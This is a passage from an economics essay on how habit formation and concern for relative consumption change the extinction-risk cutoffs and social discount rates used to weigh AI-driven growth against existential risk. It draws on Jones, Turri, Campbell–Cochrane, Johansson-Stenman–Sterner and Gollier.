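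A foresighted person who gives up a dollar for safety this year also gets used to consuming slightly less, which makes later years a little better. Giving up the dollar therefore lowers her lifetime utility by only 54% as much as it would if her reference level stayed fixed. Adaptation also reduces her gain from growth by the same fraction, so the two reductions nearly cancel when we calculate a risk cutoff.

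A calculation using Jones's model illustrates this, though the results are not Jones's own. Utility is measured so that an extra unit of consumption is worth 1 today when the reference stays fixed. With an internal habit that people foresee, a year of life is worth 6 × 0.542 = 3.25. Growth of 2% adds 0.5 to average yearly utility, for a total of 3.75. Growth of 10% adds 2.5 through higher consumption and 0.145 because people stay further ahead of the reference, for a total of 5.895. The cutoff is 1 − 3.75/5.895, or 36%, the same as with no habit.

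| Comparison weight a | External habit, or internal habit that nobody foresees | Internal habit that people foresee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 24.8% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 9.8% | 36% |
| 1 | 4.6% | 37% |

If people don't foresee their own habit formation, an internal habit gives the same cutoffs as an external one. In both cases, people pay for safety as if the reference level were fixed, while the planner knows it will change.

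The pattern is similar with R = 2 and a = 0.5 in the ratio form when the reference adjusts quickly. The cutoff is 5.7% if the habit is external and 10.3% if it is internal and foreseen. If R = 2 were estimated from choices with lasting consequences, such as how much to work after winning a lottery, it would already reflect adaptation to an internal habit. Social curvature would then be 2, and the cutoff would equal Jones's 4.9%.

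### Why the planner may want the same growth

In many standard growth models, a planner who values everyone's extra dollar at half its private value does not therefore want less saving and slower growth. Turri calls this result a "folk theorem" because it was implicit in the papers by Carroll, Overland and Weil, who never stated it.

Saving means giving up consumption now for more consumption later. Suppose a dollar saved returns $1.05 next year. An individual compares the value of a dollar today with the value of $1.05 next year. In the ratio form with instant comparison, the planner multiplies both by 1 − a. This doesn't change which is larger, so the planner saves the same amount. If r is the return on saving, both choose a growth rate of

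(r − d)/s,

where s = a + (1 − a)R is social curvature. With r = 5%, d = 2% and R = 2, that is 1.5% without comparison and 2% with a = 0.5. Comparison changes how fast the economy grows, but the individual and the planner agree on the new rate.

Turri first proves the theorem for an economy in which capital always earns the same return, then extends it to the standard models of growth through invention. In these models, people's preferences affect growth only through how fast marginal utility falls, and a constant factor doesn't change that. A reference level that adjusts slowly doesn't matter in the long run either, because under steady growth it rises as fast as consumption. The theorem doesn't rule out other reasons for a planner to disagree with the market, such as inventions that rivals can copy.

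This result doesn't apply to a planner's decision about extinction. The factor 1 − a cancels in a saving decision because both sides are consumption, but when a planner accepts a risk to survival in return for consumption, the factor scales only the consumption. Extinction destroys 6 years' worth of consumption for each year of life lost, whatever the comparison weight.

Two societies both face a 5% return and a 2% discount rate. In the first, people don't compare their consumption with anyone else's, and γ is 1.5. In the second they do, and R is 2 and a is 0.5 in the ratio form. Both grow at 2%, and their saving would respond in the same way to any change in the return, so an economist could not tell them apart by their saving. But for a permanent 1% rise in consumption with no later growth, the first society should accept an extinction risk of up to 1 in 600, and the second up to 1 in 1,200.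 For 10% growth, the cutoffs are 10.3% and 5.7%.

### When private growth is too fast

The theorem fails under Turri's alternative formula because the share of private value that the planner counts shrinks as people get richer. A dollar saved today is spent later, when society is richer and more of the dollar's private value comes from getting ahead of others. Saving therefore looks better to individuals than to the planner.

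With R = 2, k = 1, a comparison weight of 0.5 today, and the same 5% return and 2% discount rate, individuals choose 2% growth now. The growth rate they choose rises as they get richer, reaching 2.75% when consumption has grown tenfold and approaching 3%. The planner would choose 1.5% throughout. In general, individuals' growth tends towards r − d and the planner's towards (r − d)/(1 + k). If people have these preferences, their eagerness to invest in faster growth is a poor guide to how much they will benefit from it.

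People would also work too much. In Turri's model, if individuals ignore the reference, their hours may decline for a while but eventually level off, whereas the planner would let hours fall towards zero. If k = 1, wages grow at 2% a year, and a 1% rise in the reward for an hour's work raises hours by 1%, the hours the planner chooses would eventually fall by about 0.7% a year, halving in roughly a century.

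Turri gives an exception to the rule that private growth is too fast. In a model by Liu, Mian and Sufi, very low interest rates can slow growth. Individuals who ignore the reference save more and push interest rates down, so when rates are very low, private growth can be too slow.

### Disagreement during a transition

Even with the ratio form, individuals and the planner can disagree while growth is speeding up or slowing down. In the economies of Carroll and colleagues, long-run growth is the same whether people compare themselves with others or with their own past. Only the paths after a shock differ, and they differ until growth settles down because the reference level moves slowly. Turri explains that people in those economies foresee how they will adapt to their own consumption but ignore how it affects others.

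The acceleration from 2% to 10% growth shows how large the disagreement could be. With log utility, a = 0.5 and θ = 0.2, the planner's value of an extra dollar for everyone is 54% of its private value under steady 2% growth. At the moment growth jumps, it rises to 60%, because the extra dollar will add to a reference that is about to become much higher anyway. It then falls to 53% as the economy settles into 10% growth. The planner would therefore have people consume slightly more at the start of the boom and save slightly less. (This is an illustration and does not come from the papers.)

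Alvarez-Cuadrado, Monteiro and Turnovsky (2004), in *Habit Formation, Catching Up with the Joneses, and Economic Growth*, made the same comparison in a neoclassical economy, where each extra unit of capital adds less than the one before. They found that both kinds of reference change the path and speed of the economy's adjustment to its new long-run state. This happens with an external reference because people ignore their effect on one another, and with an internal habit because people try to smooth the growth rate of their consumption as well as its level.

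Alonso Carrera, Caballé and Raurich (2006) show in *Growth, habit formation, and catching-up with the Joneses* that external habits in the ratio form make an economy inefficient during the transition to steady growth, and derive the taxes that would correct this. They also warn that with this kind of habit, a plan that can't be improved by small changes may not be the best plan. Anyone calculating the best response to an AI boom should therefore compare very different plans as well as similar ones.

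### A month of fasting

Using the Campbell–Cochrane model for planning has led to disagreement. Ljungqvist and Uhlig calculated that a government could make people in that model better off by forcing everyone to consume 10% less for one month every year. The gain would be as large as that from a permanent rise in consumption of nearly 16%.

The value of a cut depends much more on its size than on how often it happens. A yearly cut of 5% is worth a 9% rise in consumption, a yearly cut of 15% is worth a 10% rise, and a yearly cut of 20% is as bad as an 8% fall. A 10% cut in one month per decade is still worth a 13% rise.

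The gain comes from the rule for the surplus-consumption ratio, S, which reacts more strongly to changes in consumption when S is low. Suppose S starts at its normal 5.7%. A 10% cut in consumption lowers it to about 1.0%. When consumption returns to normal the next month, S is now so sensitive that it overshoots and reaches about 46%. The habit has dropped from 94% of consumption to 54%, and because S returns to normal slowly, people enjoy the difference for years. (These figures come from applying the model's monthly equations to a single fast.)

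Ljungqvist and Uhlig also found that, in a version without random shocks, the planner's best policy was to destroy consumption briefly about every 25 years, which could raise S to around nine million. S is the share of consumption above the habit, so any value over 1 means that the habit is negative. With γ below 1, the problem has no solution, because a planner can always raise welfare further with a deeper cut. Campbell and Cochrane's own fit to the long historical record has a γ of about 0.7.

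Campbell and Cochrane replied in 2015, in the same journal issue as a published version of the criticism. They agreed that destroying consumption should not be beneficial in a sensible model, but attributed the result to the choice of monthly time steps. When they simulated the model day by day, making one-thirtieth of the cut each day for 30 days and then restoring consumption in the same way, destroying consumption always did harm.

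In the daily version, the sensitivity of S changes as consumption falls and recovers. A 10% fall takes S from 5.7% to about 0.2%, even lower than in the monthly version, because S becomes more sensitive on the way down. The recovery then retraces the same steps and returns S to about 5.7%. The government benefits in the monthly version because one month's sensitivity applies to the whole fall and the next month's much higher sensitivity applies to the whole recovery. Campbell and Cochrane note that if consumption could jump instantly, the government could reset everyone's habits by shutting off the electricity for a millisecond.

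Ljungqvist and Uhlig could answer that a one-day fast would bring the gain back in a daily model. Campbell and Cochrane would then let S adjust every hour. The dispute can't be settled by finding an economically correct time step, but Campbell and Cochrane's approach is more convincing because it gives a sudden change the same effect as a very fast continuous one. Both versions fit asset prices equally well, so price data can't be used to choose between them.

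For the extinction gamble, the choice affects sudden changes much more than steady growth. Under steady growth, S stays at 5.7% in either version, so the 0.31% cutoff for 10% growth remains. But an analyst using the monthly version would conclude that a brief 10% crash caused by AI is good for people. The same version would justify an extinction risk of about 0.11% just for permission to impose a yearly fast, compared with 0.30% for 10% growth. (Both figures use the model's own discount rate of 11.7%. Average yearly utility in Jones's model is 6.0083 without the fast and 6.0150 with a 16% rise in consumption.)

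Campbell and Cochrane argued in 1999 that their results would carry over to a version in which people's own past consumption sets the habit. Ljungqvist and Uhlig conclude that in the monthly model, people with such a habit would choose to fast without any government order. But they prove that under the simpler slow habit, which has a constant habit speed, destroying consumption on a path of steady growth always lowers welfare.

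### Which kind of habit people have

Researchers usually measure the strength of habit as the fraction of the reference that people subtract from their consumption, which is the comparison weight in the difference form. *Habit formation in consumption* (Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova, 2017) collects 597 estimates from 81 studies, with a mean of 0.4. Estimates from national data average 0.6 and those from household data average 0.1. The difference is still 0.5 after controlling for 30 features of the studies.

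An earlier version with 567 estimates, Havránek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2015), in *Habit Formation in Consumption*, also separates the two kinds of habit:

| Data | Mean internal habit | Mean external habit |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 0.03 (154 estimates) | 0.40 (36 estimates) |
| Whole economies | 0.46 (190 estimates) | 0.71 (187 estimates) |

The household averages suggest that people compare themselves mainly with others. If so, the amount they pay for safety doesn't reflect most of the effect of comparison, and the planner has to correct for it. An external weight of 0.40 would lower the acceptable risk for a 1% gain from 1 in 600 to 1 in 1,000. However, the 36 external estimates are weak evidence for this, and the abstract of the 2017 version doesn't repeat the finding that external habits are stronger.

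Some of the variation has little to do with preferences. Monthly data tend to give estimates about 0.3 lower, because people who buy shoes this month don't need another pair next month, which looks like the opposite of a habit. Japanese household data give a mean of −0.37. Havránek and colleagues found little sign that publication bias had distorted the average. Researchers seem to discard estimates below 0 and above 1 about equally often.

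Ravina (2005), in *Habit Persistence and Keeping Up with the Joneses*, found the opposite balance. She estimated both habits together for a representative sample of American credit-card holders, and got 0.503 for the internal habit and 0.290 for the external one. A later version with the same title (2007) reports that an economist who averaged these households' consumption and treated them as one person would find no habit. Averaging can therefore hide habits, although in the wider literature, studies of whole economies find stronger habits than studies of households do.

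If both habits are present, the external one matters more than its size suggests. With Ravina's figures and fast adjustment, getting used to one's own consumption takes away about 50 cents of each extra dollar's value, leaving 50. When everyone gets the dollar, comparison with others takes another 29 cents and leaves 21. If people foresee their own adaptation, the planner's 21 cents should be compared with the 50 cents that individuals already count, which gives a share of 42%. The acceptable risk for a 1% gain is then about 1 in 1,440, whereas the external habit alone would give 1 in 845. (Ravina did not make this calculation.)

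Most of these estimates come from the timing of people's spending, which may also reflect slow adjustment or difficulty in borrowing. Experiments can test for comparison more directly. Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues, in *Status Goods*, worked with an Indonesian bank that sold platinum credit cards to high-income customers. More customers wanted the platinum card than a plain card with identical benefits, and they were more likely to use it where others could see it. A second experiment found evidence that such goods harm other people's status. The results show external comparison among well-off customers but don't measure a comparison weight for consumption as a whole.

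### Should a planner count envy?

Even if people do feel worse when their neighbours get richer, a planner might refuse to count that feeling. A planner who counts envy has to treat a neighbour's bad luck as partly a benefit. With a = 0.5, if a fire destroys $1,000 of one person's consumption, the small gains to everyone else add up to $500. Few people would accept this as a reason to send fewer fire engines. Most would also refuse to count a sadist's pleasure in somebody else's pain, and counting envy seems objectionable for the same reason, since it gives one person a claim against another's good fortune.

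A common reply is that much of what economists measure as comparison isn't envy. When most families own a car, shops move out of town and bus routes close, so a family without one is worse off even if it resents nobody. A job applicant may need a better suit because the other applicants have bought better ones. A planner has no moral reason to ignore these real losses. The objection also doesn't apply to internal habits, because being used to something involves no ill will towards anyone. But a single estimated weight on comparison doesn't show how much of it reflects envy and how much reflects need.

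If growth reaches everyone equally, the moral question of whether to count envy may not change the answer. A planner who objects to envy can leave relative consumption out of the ratio form, but relative consumption doesn't change in a general boom, so the cutoff for R = 2 and a = 0.5 is still 5.7%. To be consistent, the planner must also leave out the satisfaction of being ahead of others, which is half of what a worker gives up by paying for safety.

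A planner could instead exclude envy by treating the reference as fixed at today's level. The cutoff for 10% growth then returns to 4.9%, and the acceptable risk for a 1% gain doubles, from 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 600. This method is seriously flawed because it counts the satisfaction of getting ahead of others as a benefit of the boom, although nobody gets ahead.

When growth is unequal, the planner can't avoid the question. Turri calculates how much of total consumption a planner would give up to have the rest shared equally. Suppose half the population consumes half the average and the other half consumes one and a half times the average. With R = 2, the planner would give up 25% without comparison and 44% in the ratio form with a = 0.5, however rich the society is. In Turri's alternative formula with k = 1, the figure is 40% today and 79% once average consumption has grown tenfold. (The percentages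 come from applying Turri's formulas to this example.)

Suppose everyone starts out equal and AI raises consumption by 57% for half the population and not at all for the rest, with no later growth. Under log utility with a = 0.5, the people left behind feel as if they had lost 12% of their consumption, and they bear the same extinction risk as everyone else. A planner who counts that loss would accept an extinction risk of up to 1.6% for the boom. Leaving out the relative part of utility raises this cutoff slightly, to 1.8%, while holding the reference at today's level instead raises it to 3.6%.

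## Adjusting the social discount rate

Making AI safer costs money now, while part of the benefit is extra consumption in later years, when people may be much richer. Economists compare the two with a discount rate, which sets how much less a dollar is worth for each year it is delayed. Gollier (2024), in *Discounting*, notes that the US government cut its official rate for judging public policies from 7% to 2% at the end of 2023. That cut raised the present value of $100 due in a century from 12 cents to almost $14.

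### The Ramsey rule

The usual formula for the discount rate comes from the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928:

discount rate = ρ + curvature × g.

Here ρ is pure time preference, the rate at which well-being itself counts for less because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption. Growth enters the formula because an extra dollar adds less to a richer person's utility.

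Gollier explains the rule with two people, John and Croesus, who consumes twice as much as John. Suppose you don't know which of them you will be, and you would accept John's losing a dollar only if Croesus gained at least four. Curvature is then 2, because doubling consumption cuts the value of a dollar to a quarter. In an economy growing at 2%, consumption doubles in 35 years, so people today are in John's position and people 35 years from now are in Croesus's. A dollar invested today should therefore return at least four dollars by then, or 4% a year. Gollier sets ρ to zero because he thinks it wrong to give people less weight for being born later.

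### Private, social and Ramsey rates

As far as Johansson-Stenman and Sterner knew, they were the first to include relative consumption in the theory of social discounting. They compare three rates:

- The private rate is the one an individual would use. She expects other people to get richer too, but ignores the effect of her own spending on them.
- The social rate is the planner's. It applies when everyone gives up consumption now and everyone gets the return later.
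- The conventional Ramsey rate uses individual risk aversion, R, as the curvature in the formula, as if each person were getting richer alone.

The private discount rate is below the Ramsey rate if people value an extra dollar more when others consume more. In a growing economy, others will consume more in the future, so a later dollar will be worth more to each person than the Ramsey rule assumes.

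If the comparison weight, a, is constant, the private and social rates are equal, because the factor 1 − a cancels as it did in the saving decision. If a grows with income, the social rate is higher than the private one, and the gap equals the yearly rate at which 1 − a shrinks. A consumption tax that rises over time would close the gap. For example, if a rises from 0.5 today to 0.6 later and today's consumption is untaxed, later consumption needs a 25% tax.

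Johansson-Stenman and Sterner give two conditions that are together sufficient for the social rate to be below the Ramsey rate. The first is that people dislike risk in other people's consumption, so they would rather their neighbours consume $40,000 for certain than either $30,000 or $50,000 on a coin toss. The second is that utility is quasi-concave in own and others' consumption, which concerns how much compensation a person needs as others get richer.

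The quasi-concavity condition doesn't seem to work as stated. Suppose utility is log c − C/4, which is quasi-concave in the usual sense and neutral towards risk in others' consumption, C. When everyone's consumption doubles from 1 to 2, the private value of a dollar halves, but the planner's value falls by two-thirds, from 0.75 to 0.25, so the social rate is above the Ramsey rate. This doesn't affect the paper's numerical examples, because they use the family of utility functions that includes the ratio and difference forms, where the social rate is below the Ramsey rate whenever R is greater than ω.

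Turri's formula, in which comparison grows with wealth, can put the three rates in order. Suppose ρ is 2%, R is 2, growth is 2%, today's comparison weight is 0.5 and k is 0.5. Today's private rate is then 5%, the social rate 5.5% and the Ramsey rate 6%. If k is 2, so that comparison grows much faster, the social rate is 7% and exceeds the Ramsey rate. (These figures combine the two papers' formulas and appear in neither.)

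### The climate examples

Johansson-Stenman and Sterner apply their formula to two well-known positions on climate policy. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a ρ of 0.1%, an R of 1 and growth of 1.3%. The American economist Martin Weitzman discussed a case in which ρ and growth are both 2% and R is 2. He later told Johansson-Stenman and Sterner that he personally preferred a ρ near zero and an R of 2.5 or 3. With social curvature, s, in place of R, a comparison weight of 0.5 gives these rates:

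| Assumptions | Ramsey rate | Social rate, ratio form | Social rate, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.75% |
| Weitzman's 2–2–2 case | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Weitzman's preference, with ρ = 0 and R = 3 | 6% | 4% | 3% |

The last row is not in their paper. Stern's rate doesn't change in the ratio form because s is also 1 when R is 1. In the 2–2–2 case, damage a century from now counts 2.7 times as much at 5% as at 6%, and 7.4 times as much at 4%.

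Johansson-Stenman and Sterner say that the effect could exceed one or two percentage points but is difficult to quantify. The comparison weight, the most important number, is hard to measure, and future growth is hard to predict. Economists also disagree about ρ, partly on ethical grounds, but this doesn't affect the difference between the social and Ramsey rates because ρ raises both equally.

Evidence on whether people dislike risk in others' consumption would help narrow the discount rate. With R = 2 and a = 0.5, the difference form implies that they do, while the ratio form implies that they prefer their neighbours' consumption to be uncertain. If surveys found that people dislike this risk, ω would have to be below two-thirds, and the rate in the 2–2–2 case would be below about 4.7%.

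### When comparison leaves saving unchanged

Arrow and Dasgupta (2009), in *Conspicuous Consumption, Inconspicuous Leisure*, had already proved that individuals and a planner choose the same consumption path if and only if *a* stays constant as everyone gets richer together.

Arrow and Dasgupta argue that, when a is constant, comparison with others does not cause the overspending many people expect. Spending more today improves a person's standing now but leaves less to spend later, when standing will matter just as much, and the two effects cancel exactly.

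They use the result to explain why surveys find that people strongly compare themselves with others, while studies of spending often don't. In a Dutch lottery that awards prizes by postcode, winners spent more but their neighbours' spending hardly changed. If a neighbour will be richer from this year on, a household has no reason to shift its own spending between years. The lottery winners' neighbours may therefore still have felt worse off.

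Arrow and Dasgupta also cite Blanchflower and Oswald's study of American happiness surveys. In that study, a rise in everyone's income improved well-being two-thirds as much as the same rise for one person, which implies a comparison weight of one-third. In the 2–2–2 case, that weight would lower the discount rate to 5.3% in the ratio form or 4.7% in the difference form.

Individuals and the planner can still disagree when a is constant. If people compare their consumption with their neighbours' but not their leisure, they work and consume more in the long run than a planner would choose. The overwork disappears if they compare leisure as strongly as consumption. The long-run discount rate in that model is unaffected either way, because the economy eventually stops growing and the return on capital settles at ρ whether individuals or the planner decide.

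*Relative Concerns on Visible Consumption*, a reply to Arrow and Dasgupta, divides consumption into goods that other people can see and goods that they can't. With this division, no well-behaved utility function makes the market's consumption path coincide with the socially optimal one. Even with fixed working hours, people consume too many visible goods and too few of the others.

### Discounting in an AI boom

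If AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, the growth term in the Ramsey rule becomes five times as large. The table applies Johansson-Stenman and Sterner's formula with ρ = 1%, R = 2 and a = 0.5. They did not do this calculation themselves.

| | Ramsey rule | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate at 2% growth | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Discount rate at 10% growth | 21% | 16% | 11% |
| Value today of $1 in ten years, at 10% growth | 12 cents | 20 cents | 33 cents |

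Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion today and would prevent an accident ten years from now that would destroy consumption but kill nobody. With 10% growth, the programme must save about $8.2 billion of consumption to be worthwhile under the Ramsey rule. The threshold falls to $5 billion in the ratio form and $3 billion in the difference form, so concern for relative consumption strengthens the case for the programme.

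Nobody knows whether the boom will happen. Gollier's method is to calculate the present value of a later dollar in each possible future and then average those values. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, and the programme saves the same amount either way, a dollar in ten years is worth 36 cents today under the Ramsey rule, which implies a discount rate of 10.1%. This is lower than the 13% found by averaging the discount rates for the two futures, because a later dollar is worth more in the slow-growth future and so that future has more influence on the result. The same method gives a rate of 8.3% in the ratio form and 6.2% in the difference form.

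Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use the same reasoning to look for signs in financial markets that investors expect transformative AI. If investors expected AI to bring very fast growth, they would save less now, and real interest rates would rise. Real rates would also rise if investors expected extinction, since nobody would save for a future without people. Using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from 89 countries, they find that higher expected growth is associated with higher long-term real rates.

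When people compare their consumption with others', long-term interest rates respond less to expected growth. If these rates rise by two percentage points because investors expect faster growth, the Ramsey rule with R = 2 implies that they expect one extra point of growth. Adding comparison with a = 0.5 raises this to 1.3 points in the ratio form and two in the difference form. Analysts who ignore comparison could therefore underestimate how much growth investors expect.

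Even the direction of the change is uncertain. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University that allows people to differ from one another. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return on stocks rises from 6% to more than 20%. The 21%, 16% and 11% in the table are therefore rates a planner could use to weigh future consumption when the path of growth is certain, not forecasts of bond yields.

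### When habits lag behind

A habit that adjusts slowly doesn't change the discount rate under steady growth. When growth speeds up, people's consumption rises further above the reference level for a while, and the value of another dollar falls almost as fast as it would if each person were the only one getting richer.

In the ratio form, if h is the growth rate of the reference, the private discount rate is

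ρ + s × g + a(R − 1)(g − h).

The last term is zero under steady growth. If growth jumps from 2% to 10% with a habit speed of 0.2, the reference is at first still growing at 2%. With R = 2 and a = 0.5, the discount rate is therefore 1 + 15 + 0.5 × 8 = 20% at the jump, and it falls towards 16% as growth in the reference catches up. For the difference form, the table uses a = 0.55 so that half of consumption is above the standard when the boom begins.

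| Years since growth accelerated | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 19% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 16.3% | 11.3% |
| Eventually | 16% | 11% |

The delay lowers the value of a dollar due in ten years from 20 cents to 17 cents in the ratio form and from 33 cents to 27 cents in the difference form. If the habit is external, the planner discounts a little more than individuals do, because the share of private value that the planner counts falls as the boom settles down. In the earlier example with log utility, that share fell from 60% to 53%, which would reduce the value of a later dollar by roughly another tenth.

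People may also get used to some goods but not others. *Optimal Planning in Habit Formation Models with Multiple Goods* (2023) models a planner who divides labour between a good that forms habits and one that doesn't. Gollier points out that goods can have separate discount rates, so a single rate may be too crude when AI makes some goods abundant and leaves others scarce.

In climate economics, *Green asset pricing* (Benmir, Jaccard and Vermandel, 2020; revised 2024) adds slow internal habits to a model of the American economy and fits it to data from 1973 to 2023. In the revision, the version of the model that predicts best combines habits with preferences that separate risk aversion from the willingness to shift consumption between years. A realistic discount factor, which requires habits in this model, raises the optimal carbon price by 32% and makes it five times as sensitive to booms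 and recessions.

That increase has a different cause from the lower rates in Johansson-Stenman and Sterner's examples. People with habits are more afraid of bad years, so they save more as a precaution and value later consumption more. The effect would disappear if growth were steady and certain. It also doesn't require a planner to correct for comparisons with others, since the habits are internal.

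### Counting comparison twice

Jones discounts utility, at an effective rate of 2%, while the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate for dollars. The utility function already accounts for an extra dollar being worth less as consumption grows, and it also accounts for consumption comparisons once an analyst has added them. Lowering the 2% rate as well would count those comparisons twice.

With R = 2 and growth of 2%, Jones's assumptions give a Ramsey rate of 6%, as in Weitzman's case. Suppose an analyst puts the ratio form with a = 0.5 into Jones's model, reads that comparison lowers the Ramsey rate from 6% to 5%, and cuts Jones's utility discount rate from 2% to 1% to match. Average yearly utility becomes 6.5 at 2% growth and 6.83 at 10% growth, and the risk cutoff is 4.9% instead of the correct 5.7%. Jones's model gives the same utilities and 4.9% cutoff without comparison, because comparison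 in this form has the same effect as halving both growth rates, and halving the utility discount rate cancels that effect.

The mistake is much larger in the difference form. The social rate there is 4%, so the analyst would cut Jones's 2% to zero, and the cutoff would rise from 23.5% to 80%.

Governments that take their discount rate from the bond market can make a similar mistake. Market rates reflect private saving decisions, and people already expect their neighbours to get richer when they make them. A market rate therefore needs no further reduction for comparison if a is constant, and it needs to be raised if a grows with income.

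Using a discount rate to value the whole AI boom causes a different problem, because the Ramsey rule applies only to small changes along a given growth path. In climate economics, Kelleher and Wagner (2018) distinguish between rates based on output growth and rates based on consumption growth after climate damage. The two possible paths are much further apart for AI.

After 20 years, consumption would be 1.5 times today's level with 2% growth and 7.4 times with 10% growth. With γ = 2, ρ = 1% and no comparison, the utility gained in that year from the faster growth is worth 0.44 years of today's consumption. Discounting the extra consumption gives 2.2 at 5%, the rate for the slow path, and 0.09 at 21%, the rate for the fast path. These estimates are off by a factor of about five in opposite directions, so the analyst has to use the utility function directly.

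### Discounting survival

Life doesn't necessarily become less valuable when money does. Suppose again that consumption grows at 10% a year, ρ is 1%, γ is 2 and people don't compare their consumption with others'. A year of life today is worth 6 years of today's consumption. Discounting that 6 at 21% a year would make a year of life 20 years from now worth only 0.09 years of today's consumption, and preventing extinction would seem barely worthwhile.

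People alive in 20 years would have a utility of 6.86, slightly more than today's 6. Discounting this at 1% a year gives 5.6, about sixty times the mistaken figure. The 21% rate gives the same answer if the analyst first lets the value of life rise with consumption. A year of life would then be worth 51 years of consumption at the future level, or 375 years at today's level, and discounting 375 at 21% a year also gives 5.6.

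Replacing the 21% discount rate with one adjusted for comparison doesn't fix the mistake. At the adjusted rate of 16%, the wrong method still gives that future year of life a value of only 0.24. The correct calculation, using the ratio form with R = 2 and a = 0.5, gives 5.4, so comparison hardly changes the value of survival.

The discount rate can also include the risk of extinction. Chow and colleagues include the probability of death in time discounting, because money is useless to someone who won't be alive to spend it. If humanity faces a 1% yearly risk of extinction that nobody can change, it is correct to add one percentage point to the discount rate for future consumption. But a safety programme that lowers the risk also lowers this addition, so the analyst has to calculate the chance of survival with and without the programme. Jones's model of a one-time gamble already multiplies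 welfare with AI by the probability of surviving, so adding the same risk to the discount rate would count it twice.
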